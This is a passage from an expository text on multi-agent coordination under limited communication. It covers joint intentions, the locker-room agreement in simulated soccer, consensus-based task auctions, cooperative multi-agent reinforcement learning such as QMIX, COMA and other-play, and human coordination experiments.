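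In the first experiments, three agents each ran a full copy of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, on overlapping pieces of a recorded sentence. By exchanging candidate phrases, they reached the same result as a single program with the whole recording, and slightly faster. They also coped with a channel that introduced errors. However, the experimenters had made the pieces overlap enough for at least one agent to hear each word in full, so the agents had to combine words but never had to reconstruct one from fragments.

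The experiments also exposed a problem that Lesser calls distraction. An agent with little evidence to constrain it would quickly produce and send a wrong phrase, and another agent would then drop its own correct phrase to work on the wrong one. Agents also repeated each other's work and sent results too late to be useful. Lesser attributes both the robustness and the waste to the agents' lack of expectations about what the others would do. A missing message therefore didn't disrupt their work, but they also couldn't avoid duplicating it. He and his colleagues spent the following decade giving agents more information about each other's plans, which they tested in a simulated vehicle-tracking network.

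### Commitments to tell the others

The theory of joint intentions, which Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque developed around 1990, does give agents expectations about each other. An agent pursuing its own goal can drop it once it discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible. If a team member did this without telling the others, they would keep working for nothing. Members of a jointly committed team therefore keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who discovers this privately can stop pursuing the goal, but must then make sure that the others find out too. If searcher 1 finds its site empty, its only remaining duty is to tell searchers 2 and 3.

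Mutual belief has the same endless levels as common knowledge, so by Halpern and Moses's theorem, agents cannot achieve it when messages may get lost. A program can only approximate it, for example by sending the news and treating an acknowledgement as sufficient.

Milind Tambe turned the theory into STEAM, a program for simulated helicopter pilots and other agents. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* explains that STEAM has both team plans and individual plans. When pilots select the team plan "engage", they form a joint intention, and each then selects an individual plan for using its own weapons. Agents also keep a record of the team's state, which they can change only through a team plan. A pilot that runs out of ammunition can therefore abandon its own attack, but it cannot decide alone that the team's attack is over.

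Announcing every change would take too many messages, so STEAM has an agent compare the penalty for sending a message with the expected penalty for staying silent. Suppose sending a message carries a penalty of 1 and acting out of step carries a penalty of 20. If there is a 4 percent chance that the others do not already know, the expected penalty for silence is 0.8, so the agent does not send the message. At 10 percent, the expected penalty is 2, so the agent sends it. Poor estimates of these probabilities lead to bad decisions. In later simulations by Pynadath and Tambe, STEAM tended to communicate more than necessary.

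In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) point out that Cohen's example of a convoy is an easy case because the messages take almost no time compared with the drive. In a helicopter battle, a pilot who must wait for a teammate's reply cannot continue if that teammate has been shot down.

### The locker-room agreement

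Stone and Veloso moved most of the coordination to the time before the agents separate. They define a class of missions in which a team can periodically share everything it knows, privately and without harm to the mission. Between these periods, the agents must act quickly while messages may get lost or come only at a limited rate, which can be zero. Spacecraft and search-and-rescue robots can face such conditions, as do soccer teams, which can talk freely before the match and at half-time but not during play.

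In the first condition, the team agrees in advance on a protocol, called a locker-room agreement, and every agent stores an identical copy. The protocol defines roles, formations, triggers for changing them, plans for common situations and a code for messages.

A role describes part of the work and leaves some freedom to whoever fills it. In Stone and Veloso's simulated soccer team, a role is a position with a home point and two ranges. The player can choose its own home point within the smaller range, and it no longer counts as being in that position if it goes beyond the larger one. A formation is a set of roles, one for each agent. It can group roles into units, such as the defence, each with a captain who can direct the others.

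Roles are not tied to particular agents, so a player can take over a vacant position. However, the agreement ranks the positions in each unit and normally allows players to move only to a more important one. Two players may still disagree about which player holds which position, since each can be sure only of its own role. Stone and Veloso therefore wrote behaviours that still work, if less well, when a player is wrong about its teammates' roles.

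The team can change formation without exchanging messages if every player can observe the trigger. The soccer team starts with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards (4-4-2). If it is behind by at least as many goals as there are minutes left, it switches to 3-3-4, and if it is ahead by that many, to 8-2-0. All the players follow the score and the clock, so they switch together. The score serves the same purpose as the weather for Goldman and Zilberstein's two rovers.

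Plans for common situations, or set plays, work in a similar way. When the referee announces a corner kick, every player knows the places to fill. Each player works out which position should fill which place so that the players move as little as possible in total. Since they all do the same calculation from the same formation, they should get the same answer.

Messages help the team, but players can act without them. All 22 players on both sides share one channel, and each can hear only one message every 200 milliseconds. If everyone talked as fast as possible, a player would hear one message in 42. So each message also includes the sender's current position, the formation it believes the team is using and the time the team adopted it. A player who hears of a more recent formation switches to it, and one who hears of an older formation corrects the sender. This works like the numbering rule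 for orders, with times in place of numbers. A player who asks where a teammate is and gets no answer passes the ball to where it guesses the teammate is.

If ten players answered a question at once, they would drown each other out, so the agreement staggers their replies by shirt number. When player 8 asks everyone a question, player 9 answers immediately, player 7 after 200 milliseconds, player 10 after 400, player 6 after 600, and so on.

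### Controlled matches and a tournament

Stone and Veloso tested the teamwork by playing a team against a version of itself that had fixed positions and no set plays. The players otherwise behaved identically. Stone and Veloso ran 38 ten-minute games for each comparison because results varied greatly from game to game.

| Team facing the rigid version | Won | Drawn | Lost | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
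| Flexible positions and set plays | 34 | 3 | 1 | 223–82 |
| Flexible positions only | 26 | 6 | 6 | 157–87 |
| Set plays only | 28 | 5 | 5 | 187–108 |

Only the teamwork differed, so it must account for these margins. Each part helped by itself, and the two together helped more. But the opponent was weak in the respect being tested, because its players could not adjust their positions to the ball. The matches are good evidence against earlier critics' claim that a pre-agreed protocol has to be rigid. They do not compare the protocol with a team that negotiates as it plays.

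Stone and Veloso chose the triggers by playing six formations against each other. Over 120 games, the 8-2-0 formation scored 156 goals and conceded 96. It had the best ratio of the six but by far the fewest goals, so it suits a team that is protecting a lead.

In separate tests of the messages, staggering the replies raised the average number that got through from 1 to 8.1 out of 10. When the goalkeeper announced a new formation once, from the end of the field, fewer than half the players heard it directly, and the others learned of it from teammates. The whole team took 3.4 seconds on average to switch, though the slowest switch took almost 24 seconds. When a midfielder made the announcement, the average was 1.3 seconds.

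The team also faced opponents who repeated its old messages to confuse it. Each genuine message contained a code that the sender calculated from its shirt number and the time, and players ignored anything more than a second old. They rejected all 73 false messages, but also ignored one genuine message because its sender's clock was off. However, the opponents only copied messages. If they had tried to work out the code, they could probably have broken it after a few messages, since it was the shirt number multiplied by the time plus 37. Stone and Veloso acknowledge that simple codes can be cracked and recommend proper encryption when secrecy matters.

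At RoboCup-97, a tournament for soccer-playing programs, the team came fourth out of 29. It won five of its seven games, outscoring its opponents 62 to 14 in the match-by-match results (the paper's abstract gives 67 to 9 over six games). Stone and Veloso do not offer this as scientific validation, and the details support their caution. The champions, AT-Humboldt, beat the team 6–0 largely because their players could kick the ball faster than anyone had expected. The simulator had no maximum ball speed, and the organizers added one right after the competition.

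Stone and Veloso had also entered the rigid version of their team, and the flexible version beat it 6–0 in a match that came close to an experiment. But the rigid version had won all four of its earlier matches by a combined 49–4. Individual skill was evidently enough to beat most opponents, so the tournament placing doesn't show how much the teamwork added. ISIS, a team from Tambe's group that used STEAM, won the match for third place 2–1 in overtime, but that result is also weak evidence about rival architectures.

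### Bidding for several tasks at once

Soccer has a fixed number of roles, which the designers know beforehand. Robots that must divide up a list of sites that becomes known only during the mission often use the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Han-Lim Choi, Luc Brunet and Jonathan How published in 2009. Unlike the contract net, it needs no manager. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) describes CBBA's aim as maximizing the total score of all agents' paths without assigning any task to two agents. The agents alternate between two phases.

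In the first phase, each agent builds an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, without communicating. It repeatedly adds the task that raises its own score most, provided its bid for that task beats the highest one it has recorded. In the second phase, neighbours exchange their records of the highest bids and which agents made them. An agent that has been outbid on a task drops that task and every task it added later. The phases repeat until nothing changes.

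Suppose robot A is at the start of a road, robot B is at kilometre 4, and they must visit site X at kilometre 6 and site Y at kilometre 7. Each robot bids the extra distance a site would add to its trip, and the lowest bid wins. Both plan to visit X and then Y. A bids 6 kilometres for X and B bids 2, so B wins X. A must then drop Y as well, because its bid of 1 kilometre assumed it would already be at X. Without that stop, A would have to drive 7 kilometres to Y, so B takes both sites and drives 3 kilometres in total. If B's bids never reach A, A also drives to both sites, and the team covers 10 kilometres.

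*Tracking multiple targets with multiple radars using Distributed Auctions* (2023) notes that CBBA guarantees at least half of the best possible score. This is because, with reliable messages and diminishing returns, the agents reach the same assignment as a central greedy planner, which has the same guarantee. The road example lacks diminishing returns, since Y adds 3 kilometres to B's route by itself but only 1 kilometre after X. The guarantee therefore does not cover every mission in which robots try to save distance.

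Agents with different maps can still reach an assignment without conflicts because they compare bids rather than maps, though the assignment may be poor. Exchanging bids takes many messages. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) had agents send messages in response to events instead of continuously. They proved that the solutions are as good as CBBA's, and in simulations their method used up to 52 percent fewer messages.

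### Bundles when messages get lost

A robot with a long bundle can plan an efficient route, but it also claims more tasks, and the other robots have to be told about each claim. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026) measured this trade-off for a version of CBBA in which robots do not have to act in step. Four robots had to visit ten known targets on an empty 19-by-19 grid. Lott and Honary ran the same 300 layouts with bundles of 1 to 12 tasks, first with perfect communication and then with a 25 percent chance that a message would fail to reach any given recipient.

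With perfect communication, raising the bundle limit from 1 task to 12 reduced the team's total travel from 81 steps to 66. When messages were lost, total travel rose by 20 percent to about 97 steps with a limit of 1, and by 65 percent to about 108 steps with a limit of 12. The least travel, about 94 steps, then came with a limit of 2. A team that kept the limit of 12, which was best under perfect communication, would have travelled 14 percent farther than necessary. The mission finished earliest with a limit of 1 in both conditions, because long bundles leave most of the work to a few robots.

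Lott and Honary also tested a method in which each robot plans for its teammates as well as itself, then uses messages to correct the differences. With a quarter of the messages lost, these robots still did best with long bundles and travelled about 66 steps in total. Lott and Honary suggest that predicting teammates makes robots less dependent on hearing from them. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate prediction as the cause, but it fits the soccer results, where players who could compute the same plan did not have to send it.

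*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), by the same two researchers, compared six methods under 25 communication conditions, including some in which losses came in bursts or grew with distance. When robots had to divide up all the targets before moving, two methods produced complete, stable assignments in every condition: the prediction method and one in which each robot solves the same matching problem. The version of CBBA failed to do so as communication got worse.

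### Writing the problem as shared costs

Distributed constraint optimization is a more general way to state such problems. Each agent controls one or more variables, such as the direction in which its sensor points, and each cost function $f_i$ depends on only a few of them, written $\mathbf{x}^i$. The agents must choose values that minimize

$$\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}^i).$$

For the three searchers, each variable is the site a searcher chooses, and a cost might apply whenever two searchers choose the same site. The cost functions also show which agents affect each other. If two sensors can never see the same target, no cost links them, and they may not need to communicate directly. Algorithms use this structure to determine which messages to send.

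Some of these algorithms find the best solution, unlike CBBA, but the work can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016) lists the assumptions of the classical version: the agents cooperate and have complete knowledge of their own state and the environment, the effects of actions are certain, and nothing changes while the agents search for a solution. The classical version suits agents that plan together before they separate. Later versions allow for either a changing environment or an uncertain one, but Fioretto and colleagues knew of none that allowed for both.

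### How many messages are enough

Vidal (2003), in *A Method for Solving Distributed Service Allocation Problems*, used a problem of this kind to test how a team's performance depends on the amount of communication. He placed seven sensors and seven stationary targets at random. Each sensor can look in one of three directions. Each target, which the simulation treats as an agent, asks a fixed number of the nearest sensors to turn towards it, and each sensor turns in the direction with the most requests. Vidal generated 100 layouts and compared the results with the best of the $3^7 = 2187$ possible combinations of directions.

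When targets contacted three sensors each, the team almost always got stuck at a very poor setting. With four, the results were spread fairly evenly between good and bad. With five, the team reached the best setting 98 percent of the time. Vidal calls this sudden change a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. Below the threshold, each sensor receives requests from too few targets for the most popular request to be a good guide to what the whole team needs.

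The figure of five contacts per target applies only to this set-up. Vidal tested a single team size, so a team of seventy might need five, fifty or some other number. Two sensors must see a target to locate it, but the scoring formula as printed gives the same value to a target seen by one sensor as to a target seen by two.

Choosing when to send a message is a separate problem. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, divide a mission into periods in which each agent pursues a local goal alone. At the end of each period, the agents exchange their positions, which lowers the team's score by a fixed amount, and receive new local goals. If the possible local goals are given, a computer can find the best goals and length for each period in polynomial time, because the agents start every period with full knowledge of the situation.

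They tested a simpler version on the earlier problem of two rovers that must meet even though their moves sometimes fail, using a 10-by-10 grid. After every exchange, the rovers head for the midpoint between them. Before the mission, a computer calculates, for each distance, the earliest time when one exchange would be better than none. If moves succeed 40 percent of the time and the rovers are 5 cells apart, they should exchange messages after 4 steps when the penalty for a message equals that for one move, and after 9 steps when it equals that for ten moves.

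When the chance of success was 20 percent and each message counted as one move, the agents exchanged positions 6.7 times on average and had a joint cost of 63.8. Agents that exchanged positions after every step, with messages that weren't counted, did so 31.4 times and had a joint cost of 62.9. The first group therefore got nearly the same result with about a fifth of the messages.

In Goldman and Zilberstein's results, the drop in joint cost from 69.3 to 62.9 is probably a better estimate of the benefit of communication than the larger drop from 104.9. The 104.9 is for agents that never communicate, and the 69.3 is for agents that were allowed to send messages but on average sent none. Both groups were in effect walking to a fixed meeting point, so their costs should have been about the same. Goldman and Zilberstein calculated the first figure from a formula and obtained the second by simulation,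 possibly with different starting distances.

### What the simulated worlds leave out

In Goldman and Zilberstein's simulation, every message arrives and immediately reveals both agents' positions. Their method calculates when the benefit of a message outweighs the penalty for sending it, but doesn't address what to do when a message may not arrive. Stone and Veloso's players can miss messages, but those they hear arrive instantly.

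Random losses are also easier to handle than most real ones. Repeating a message overcomes them, as with the general's three messengers, but does not help when a hill blocks the signal. Lott and Honary's larger comparison includes losses in bursts, but not for the messages robots send before moving. These announce which cell a robot will enter, to prevent collisions, and they always arrive. The results therefore do not show how often robots would block or hit each other if those messages got lost.

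The bidding methods also depend on agents knowing how valuable a task is or how much effort it will take. Lott and Honary's robots know where every target is, and no obstacles block their way. But suppose a robot wins a site by bidding 6 kilometres against another robot's 8, and a collapsed bridge on its route makes the real distance 20. Auctions tend to select such mistakes, because the agent that most underestimates the effort is the most likely to win. A robot in contact with the others could give the task back when it reached the bridge, but an isolated one can only make the detour or abandon the site, while the robot that bid 8 assumes the site is being handled.

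A disloyal agent can do the same thing on purpose. If it outbids everyone for every task and then does none of them, the loyal agents will follow the rules and leave the tasks alone.

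## Simulations of learned teamwork

Stone and Veloso wrote their soccer team's roles, formations and codes by hand. A program can also find such rules by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a simulator runs the mission many times and rewards the team according to the common objective, while a learning program adjusts the agents' behaviour to increase that reward.

When each agent learns by itself, its surroundings keep changing because they include other agents that are also learning. Most researchers therefore let agents learn together and separate them only afterwards. They call this centralized training with decentralized execution, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for cooperating agents. Centralized execution would be simpler, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that it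 assumes fast, free and perfect communication during the mission.

### What remains after training

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the approach by who may use which information. During training, the learning program can use the full state of the simulated world and every agent's history of observations and actions. The policy it produces for agent $i$ can use only that agent's own history, $h_i$:

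$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i).$$

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also counts other help that agents lose at execution, such as access to each other's policies. This training usually takes place in a simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) warns that the training needs central infrastructure, which some fully distributed systems lack.

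After training, the designer copies each policy into its agent, but not the reward or the rest of the training setup. The policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that training has set. It makes the agent likely to repeat what earned reward in the simulator, but does not state the common objective anywhere, so a commander who wants the searchers to look for something else cannot simply edit the objective.

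### Splitting the team's value

Suppose two searchers choose between sites worth 10 and 9. The team gets 19 if they split up and 10 if both go to the richer site. A searcher that learns only that the team got 10 cannot tell how much its own choice contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In value decomposition, the learning program estimates $Q_{tot}(h, a)$, the total reward that the team can expect if it takes the joint action $a$ after the histories $h$. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

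$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{tot}(h', a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the best value it expects from the next step. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The simplest version of the method represents the team's value as a sum:

$$Q_{tot}(h, a) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Each agent can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$ without hearing from the others, because raising any one term also raises the sum. $Q_i$ is a local objective that is learned in training rather than written by a designer.

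A sum of individual values cannot represent the fact that one searcher's best site depends on where the other goes. If the searchers try all four combinations equally often and the program chooses the individual values that minimize squared error, each searcher's value is 7.375 for the richer site and 6.875 for the other.

| Searcher 1's site | Searcher 2's site | Team's reward | Sum of individual values |
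|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 14.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 19 | 14.25 |
| 9 | 10 | 19 | 14.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 13.75 |

Both searchers therefore go to the richer site, and the team collects 10 instead of 19.

The failure depends on what the searchers try during training. If searcher 1 already goes mostly to the richer site and searcher 2 mostly to the other, they almost never swap places. A sum fits the other three combinations of sites exactly, so each searcher keeps to its own site.

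Rashid and colleagues' method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible formula. It keeps the condition that the agents' individual best choices must together form the best joint choice:

$$\arg\max_a Q_{tot}(h,a) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1), \ldots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big).$$

This holds if increasing an individual value never lowers the team's value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

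A mixing network combines the individual values using non-negative weights. A second set of networks calculates these weights from the full state, so the mixture can vary by situation. The designer can discard all of these networks after training, since an agent needs only its own $Q_i$ to rank its actions.

Suppose a team earns 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Switching to B adds 7 if the other agent has chosen B and 1 if it hasn't, so no sum of individual agents' values can fit these rewards, although the closest one would still rank B first. QMIX can fit them because switching to B always helps. It cannot fit the searchers' table, where the same switch helps or hurts depending on what the other searcher does. Rashid and colleagues cite a finding by Mahajan and colleagues that this limitation can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that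 more random exploration makes the problem worse.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

COMA, a method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, does not split the team's value. It trains a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of a joint action in the full state. To judge what agent $i$ did, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts the average value of everything agent $i$ might have done instead:

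$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big).$$

Training makes the action more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose both searchers are at the richer site and searcher 1 picks each site half the time. Its choice is worth 10, while the average over its two options is $(10+19)/2 = 14.5$. The difference of $-4.5$ makes searcher 1 less likely to choose that site again. If searcher 2 had gone to the other site, the difference for the same choice would have been $19 - 14 = 5$. Once one searcher clearly favours a site, the other learns to go to the other site.

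COMA's comparison resembles a difference reward, but it compares the agent's action with the other actions the agent could have taken, rather than with the agent's absence. The critic is used only during training, so it can draw on information that no isolated agent would have. However, according to Rashid and colleagues, such a critic becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents, and methods of this type can get stuck on a mediocre policy.

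### StarCraft battles

To compare these methods, Rashid and colleagues built a set of battles in the game StarCraft II. A separate agent with limited sight controls each unit, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. QMIX won more often and learned faster than COMA, the additive split, and agents that learned independently. Its advantage was greatest in harder battles and in teams with several types of unit.

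These results are from 2020, and QMIX is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of another baseline, MAPPO, which also trains with a central critic and uses no messages. On a difficult map called Corridor, MAPPO won 42 percent of the battles after 2 million simulated steps and 77 percent after 4 million. Such teams can learn to fight without communicating, but they need far more practice than anyone could give them on a real mission.

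### Partners that trained apart

Good policies often depend on an arbitrary choice. In one training run, the searchers may learn that searcher 1 takes the richer site, and in another run that searcher 2 does. Either pair collects 19. But if searcher 1 from the first run is paired with searcher 2 from the second, both go to the richer site and collect 10 between them.

Researchers measure this problem by exchanging partners between training runs. If $J$ is a pair's expected score, and $\pi$ and $\rho$ are two separately trained pairs, their cross-play score is

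$$XP(\pi,\rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[J(\pi^1,\rho^2) + J(\rho^1,\pi^2)\big].$$

A pair's self-play score is what it earns with the partner from its own training run.

The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game that *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) proposed as a benchmark. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order of rank, for a maximum score of 25, and can give a limited number of hints about the colours or ranks of a partner's cards. They have no separate channel for messages, so they can communicate only through their actions in the game, as in Witsenhausen's problem.

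In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve pairs of agents with each of four methods. The pairs differed in their network structure and random starting points.

| Training method | Average self-play score | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Base method with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Base method with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
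| Base method with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The base method produced agents that worked nearly perfectly with their own teammates but were almost useless to anyone else. For example, one agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

### Removing arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, a method that removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. They illustrate it with two strangers who each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but with partners from other training runs they average only about 0.11, because their choices match one time in nine. The tenth lever is the only one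 that both strangers can single out, and choosing it gives them 0.9.

To find such choices, other-play maximizes the score with a partner whose labels have a different meaning:

$$\max_\pi \; E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Here $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so the training program randomly renames them for each player in every game. A rule such as "blue means discard the first card" then fails, since the partner may see the blue cards as red. The agents must rely on rules that don't depend on the colours' names.

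Other-play does not remove every private convention. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play the fifth card", a rule that treats all colours alike. Having agents predict whether their own cards are playable also raised the cross-play score, but Hu and colleagues note that the task's inventors designed it specifically for Hanabi.

Other-play also requires the designer to know which labels are interchangeable. Finding them is a hard computational problem, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They got competitive results without this knowledge by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one before it. Relabelling would not help the two searchers, because the sites are already distinguishable by their values. The searchers need to settle which of them goes to which site.

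A designer can avoid the problem by deploying a whole team from one training run, because the team's arbitrary conventions then work as a protocol agreed in advance. The problem arises when a replacement comes from a later run or when agents from different manufacturers meet.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play Hanabi with two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with the program that used other-play and 9.15 with the one trained by ordinary self-play. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points, so its success with similar agents did not carry over to people.

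### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Hu and colleagues' agents differed in their networks, but the same code trained them all. Separate companies would write their own versions, and small differences might break the coordination. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this for other-play in Yokai, another cooperative game. They made 22 versions of the training program and ran each eight times, then kept the 11 versions whose agents played well enough with their own training partners.

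Agents from separate runs of the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the margin of error, so changing the code did not make cross-play measurably worse. Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game and one method. They also produced all the versions themselves by changing selected settings, so the test does not show what would happen if another group misunderstood the description of other-play.

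Partners may not have used the same method. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides simulated human partners for Hanabi, trained partly on more than 100,000 games between people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) trains an agent with a population of partners, an idea Hu and colleagues had tried without success.

Language models do not show the same collapse in Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams made up only of the stronger of two models averaged 14.9 points, and teams of the weaker model averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, although this evidence is preliminary. The models play much worse than specialists paired with familiar partners, but much better than the base method's agents paired with strangers. They are not reliable in general. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler,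 Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that different models often failed to coordinate in simpler games.

### Learning which messages to send

Agents can also learn to communicate. A network turns each agent's history into a message, usually a list of numbers, which the other agents use when they choose their actions. Training adjusts the messages along with the actions, so nobody has to design a code by hand. Charalambous and colleagues favour designing messages and decisions together, because a system that first communicates and then decides may send information it doesn't need for its decisions.

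Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation*, gave QMIX agents extra information during StarCraft battles. Knowing the full state did not improve their play, but a summary that gave more weight to relevant teammates did.

One way to save bandwidth is to limit messages throughout training. When Zuo and colleagues tried this, the team performed worse as they allowed fewer messages. They argue that the agents then have to learn how to cooperate while also learning when to stay silent.

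Their own method, MUTE, trains the team with an unlimited channel first. It then estimates the value of agent $i$'s message by comparing the team's actions with and without it:

$$\Delta Q_i = Q_{tot}(h,a) - Q_{tot}(h,\tilde a).$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the joint action if the others do not receive the message and the sender acts as before. This is COMA's comparison applied to messages. In a final stage, training weakens the messages with low estimated value while keeping each agent's estimates close to those it had with the full channel. Without the requirement to keep the estimates close, the win rate on one StarCraft map fell from about 95 percent to below 30.

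With it, the team still won about 94 percent of its battles on that map while using less than 5 percent of the channel. In Hallway, a test in which agents must arrive at the same moment, the team won every game using 1 percent of the channel. On Corridor, the team won 73 percent of its battles using about 1 percent, but this is weaker evidence for the method because MAPPO did slightly better there without any messages.

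### Removing the channel after training

A team that trains with a perfect channel may come to depend on it. Zuo and colleagues tested this by dropping messages from trained teams. On several tasks, the win rates of teams trained with other communication methods fell sharply once they lost more than 20 to 30 percent of their messages. On the map where MUTE had kept less than 5 percent of the messages, it still won about 90 percent of its battles when 80 percent of its messages were dropped. But the few messages left after pruning can be essential, and in a group version of Hallway MUTE also failed at most loss rates.

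Li and colleagues instead prepare agents for silence by closing the channel gradually during training. Each agent learns to reconstruct, from its own history, the information $v_i$ that it would have received from the others. It acts on a mixture of this reconstruction, $\hat v_i$, and the real information:

$$\bar v_i = \alpha\,\hat v_i + (1-\alpha)\,v_i.$$

The weight $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, so by the end of training the agents use only their reconstructions. In most of the StarCraft battles that Li and colleagues tested, these agents did about as well as a team that could still communicate, and sometimes better. Agents that kept the full channel throughout training and then had to rely on reconstructions did worse.

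An agent can reconstruct only what it can predict from its own observations, such as a nearby teammate's intentions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the agents' observations are unrelated. The method also cannot replace an order, because an isolated agent cannot tell from what it has seen that its commander has changed the mission.

### New situations and new goals

The researchers usually test agents in the simulator used to train them. Some newer StarCraft battles vary the starting positions and unit types so that agents cannot rely on a memorized strategy. These variations test agents on new versions of a familiar task, but not on events that the simulator never produces. If neither searcher ever breaks down during training, each may learn to always leave the other's site alone. After a real breakdown, the remaining searcher's policy would still select an action,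 but the training scores don't show whether that action would be sensible.

In these experiments, the goal also stays the same after training. The StarCraft agents always try to win the battle, and the Hanabi agents always try to score points. Agents that calculate their marginal contributions can use new site values as soon as they receive them. A trained policy can do this only if the values were among its inputs and varied during training. A designer can prepare agents for many goals this way, but high scores on those goals do not show how the agents would handle a different kind of goal.

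For a goal outside that range, the designer has to train new policies and send them to the agents. If only some agents receive them, the team becomes a mixture of separately trained agents. Such mixtures averaged 2.52 points in Hanabi with the base method.

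## Experiments with people

Two strangers facing a new task have no agreed protocol, like separately trained Hanabi agents. But they share a language and much of their culture, which can partly replace an agreement.

### Matching a stranger

Suppose two people in separate rooms each name a whole number from 1 to 10, and both win a prize if they name the same one. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game, because every match is worth the same and both players want one. Each of the ten possible matches is a stable outcome. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one over another, so an analysis based only on payoffs predicts that the players will choose at random and match one time in ten.

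The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people do better than this by using features that do not affect the payoffs, such as words, colours or positions. A choice that stands out in this way is a focal point. The number 1 is a good candidate because it comes first. If a share $p_i$ of people choose option $i$, two people drawn at random match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If 60 percent name 1 and the rest spread evenly over the other nine numbers, two strangers match about 38 percent of the time.

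People might also match by accident, if many of them like the same number. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, therefore compared people who picked freely with people who were trying to match a stranger. Those trying to match did so surprisingly often, and in some tasks their answers differed from those of the free pickers, as Schelling's idea predicts. For example, someone who might name a favourite number when picking freely has a reason to name 1 when trying to match.

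But the two groups' answers differed in relatively few tasks, and the difference has two possible explanations. The players may have looked for a rule that singles out one option for both of them, or each may have guessed, perhaps wrongly, what the other would pick spontaneously. In 2010, Bardsley and colleagues added a third group, who had to guess what others had picked, to distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters for machines because a designer can program a rule such as "take the option that is most clearly unique", but a machine would need to know something about a stranger to guess what the stranger likes.

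These experiments add a way to choose among stable outcomes with equal payoffs, by picking the one with the most striking label. This works only if both players see the same labels and find the same one striking. Other-play, by contrast, keeps agents from relying on interchangeable labels. Two robots from different manufacturers might not even number the sites in the same order. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share more of people's associations.

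Matching also becomes harder when the players' interests differ. In the most extreme cases that Crawford and colleagues tested in 2008, people chose between two options, and a payoff difference of only 2 percent made them match less often than if they had chosen at random. If each player chooses the option that pays them slightly more, they never match. A designer who gives agents slightly different local objectives could cause the same problem.

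### Choosing a colour that no neighbour has

Focal points don't help the three searchers, who need to make different choices. Kearns, Suri and Montfort (2006) studied a larger problem of this type in *An Experimental Study of the Coloring Problem on Human Subject Networks*. In each game, 38 students each controlled one point in a network and had five minutes to choose colours so that no two neighbours had the same one. They could change colours at any time but could not talk. They had only the minimum number of colours the network required, and a student earned $5 for each success.

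The students solved 31 of the 38 games, half of those within 44 seconds. Four of the six networks were based on a ring. The other two grew one member at a time. Newcomers linked mostly to members who already had many links, which produces a few hubs.

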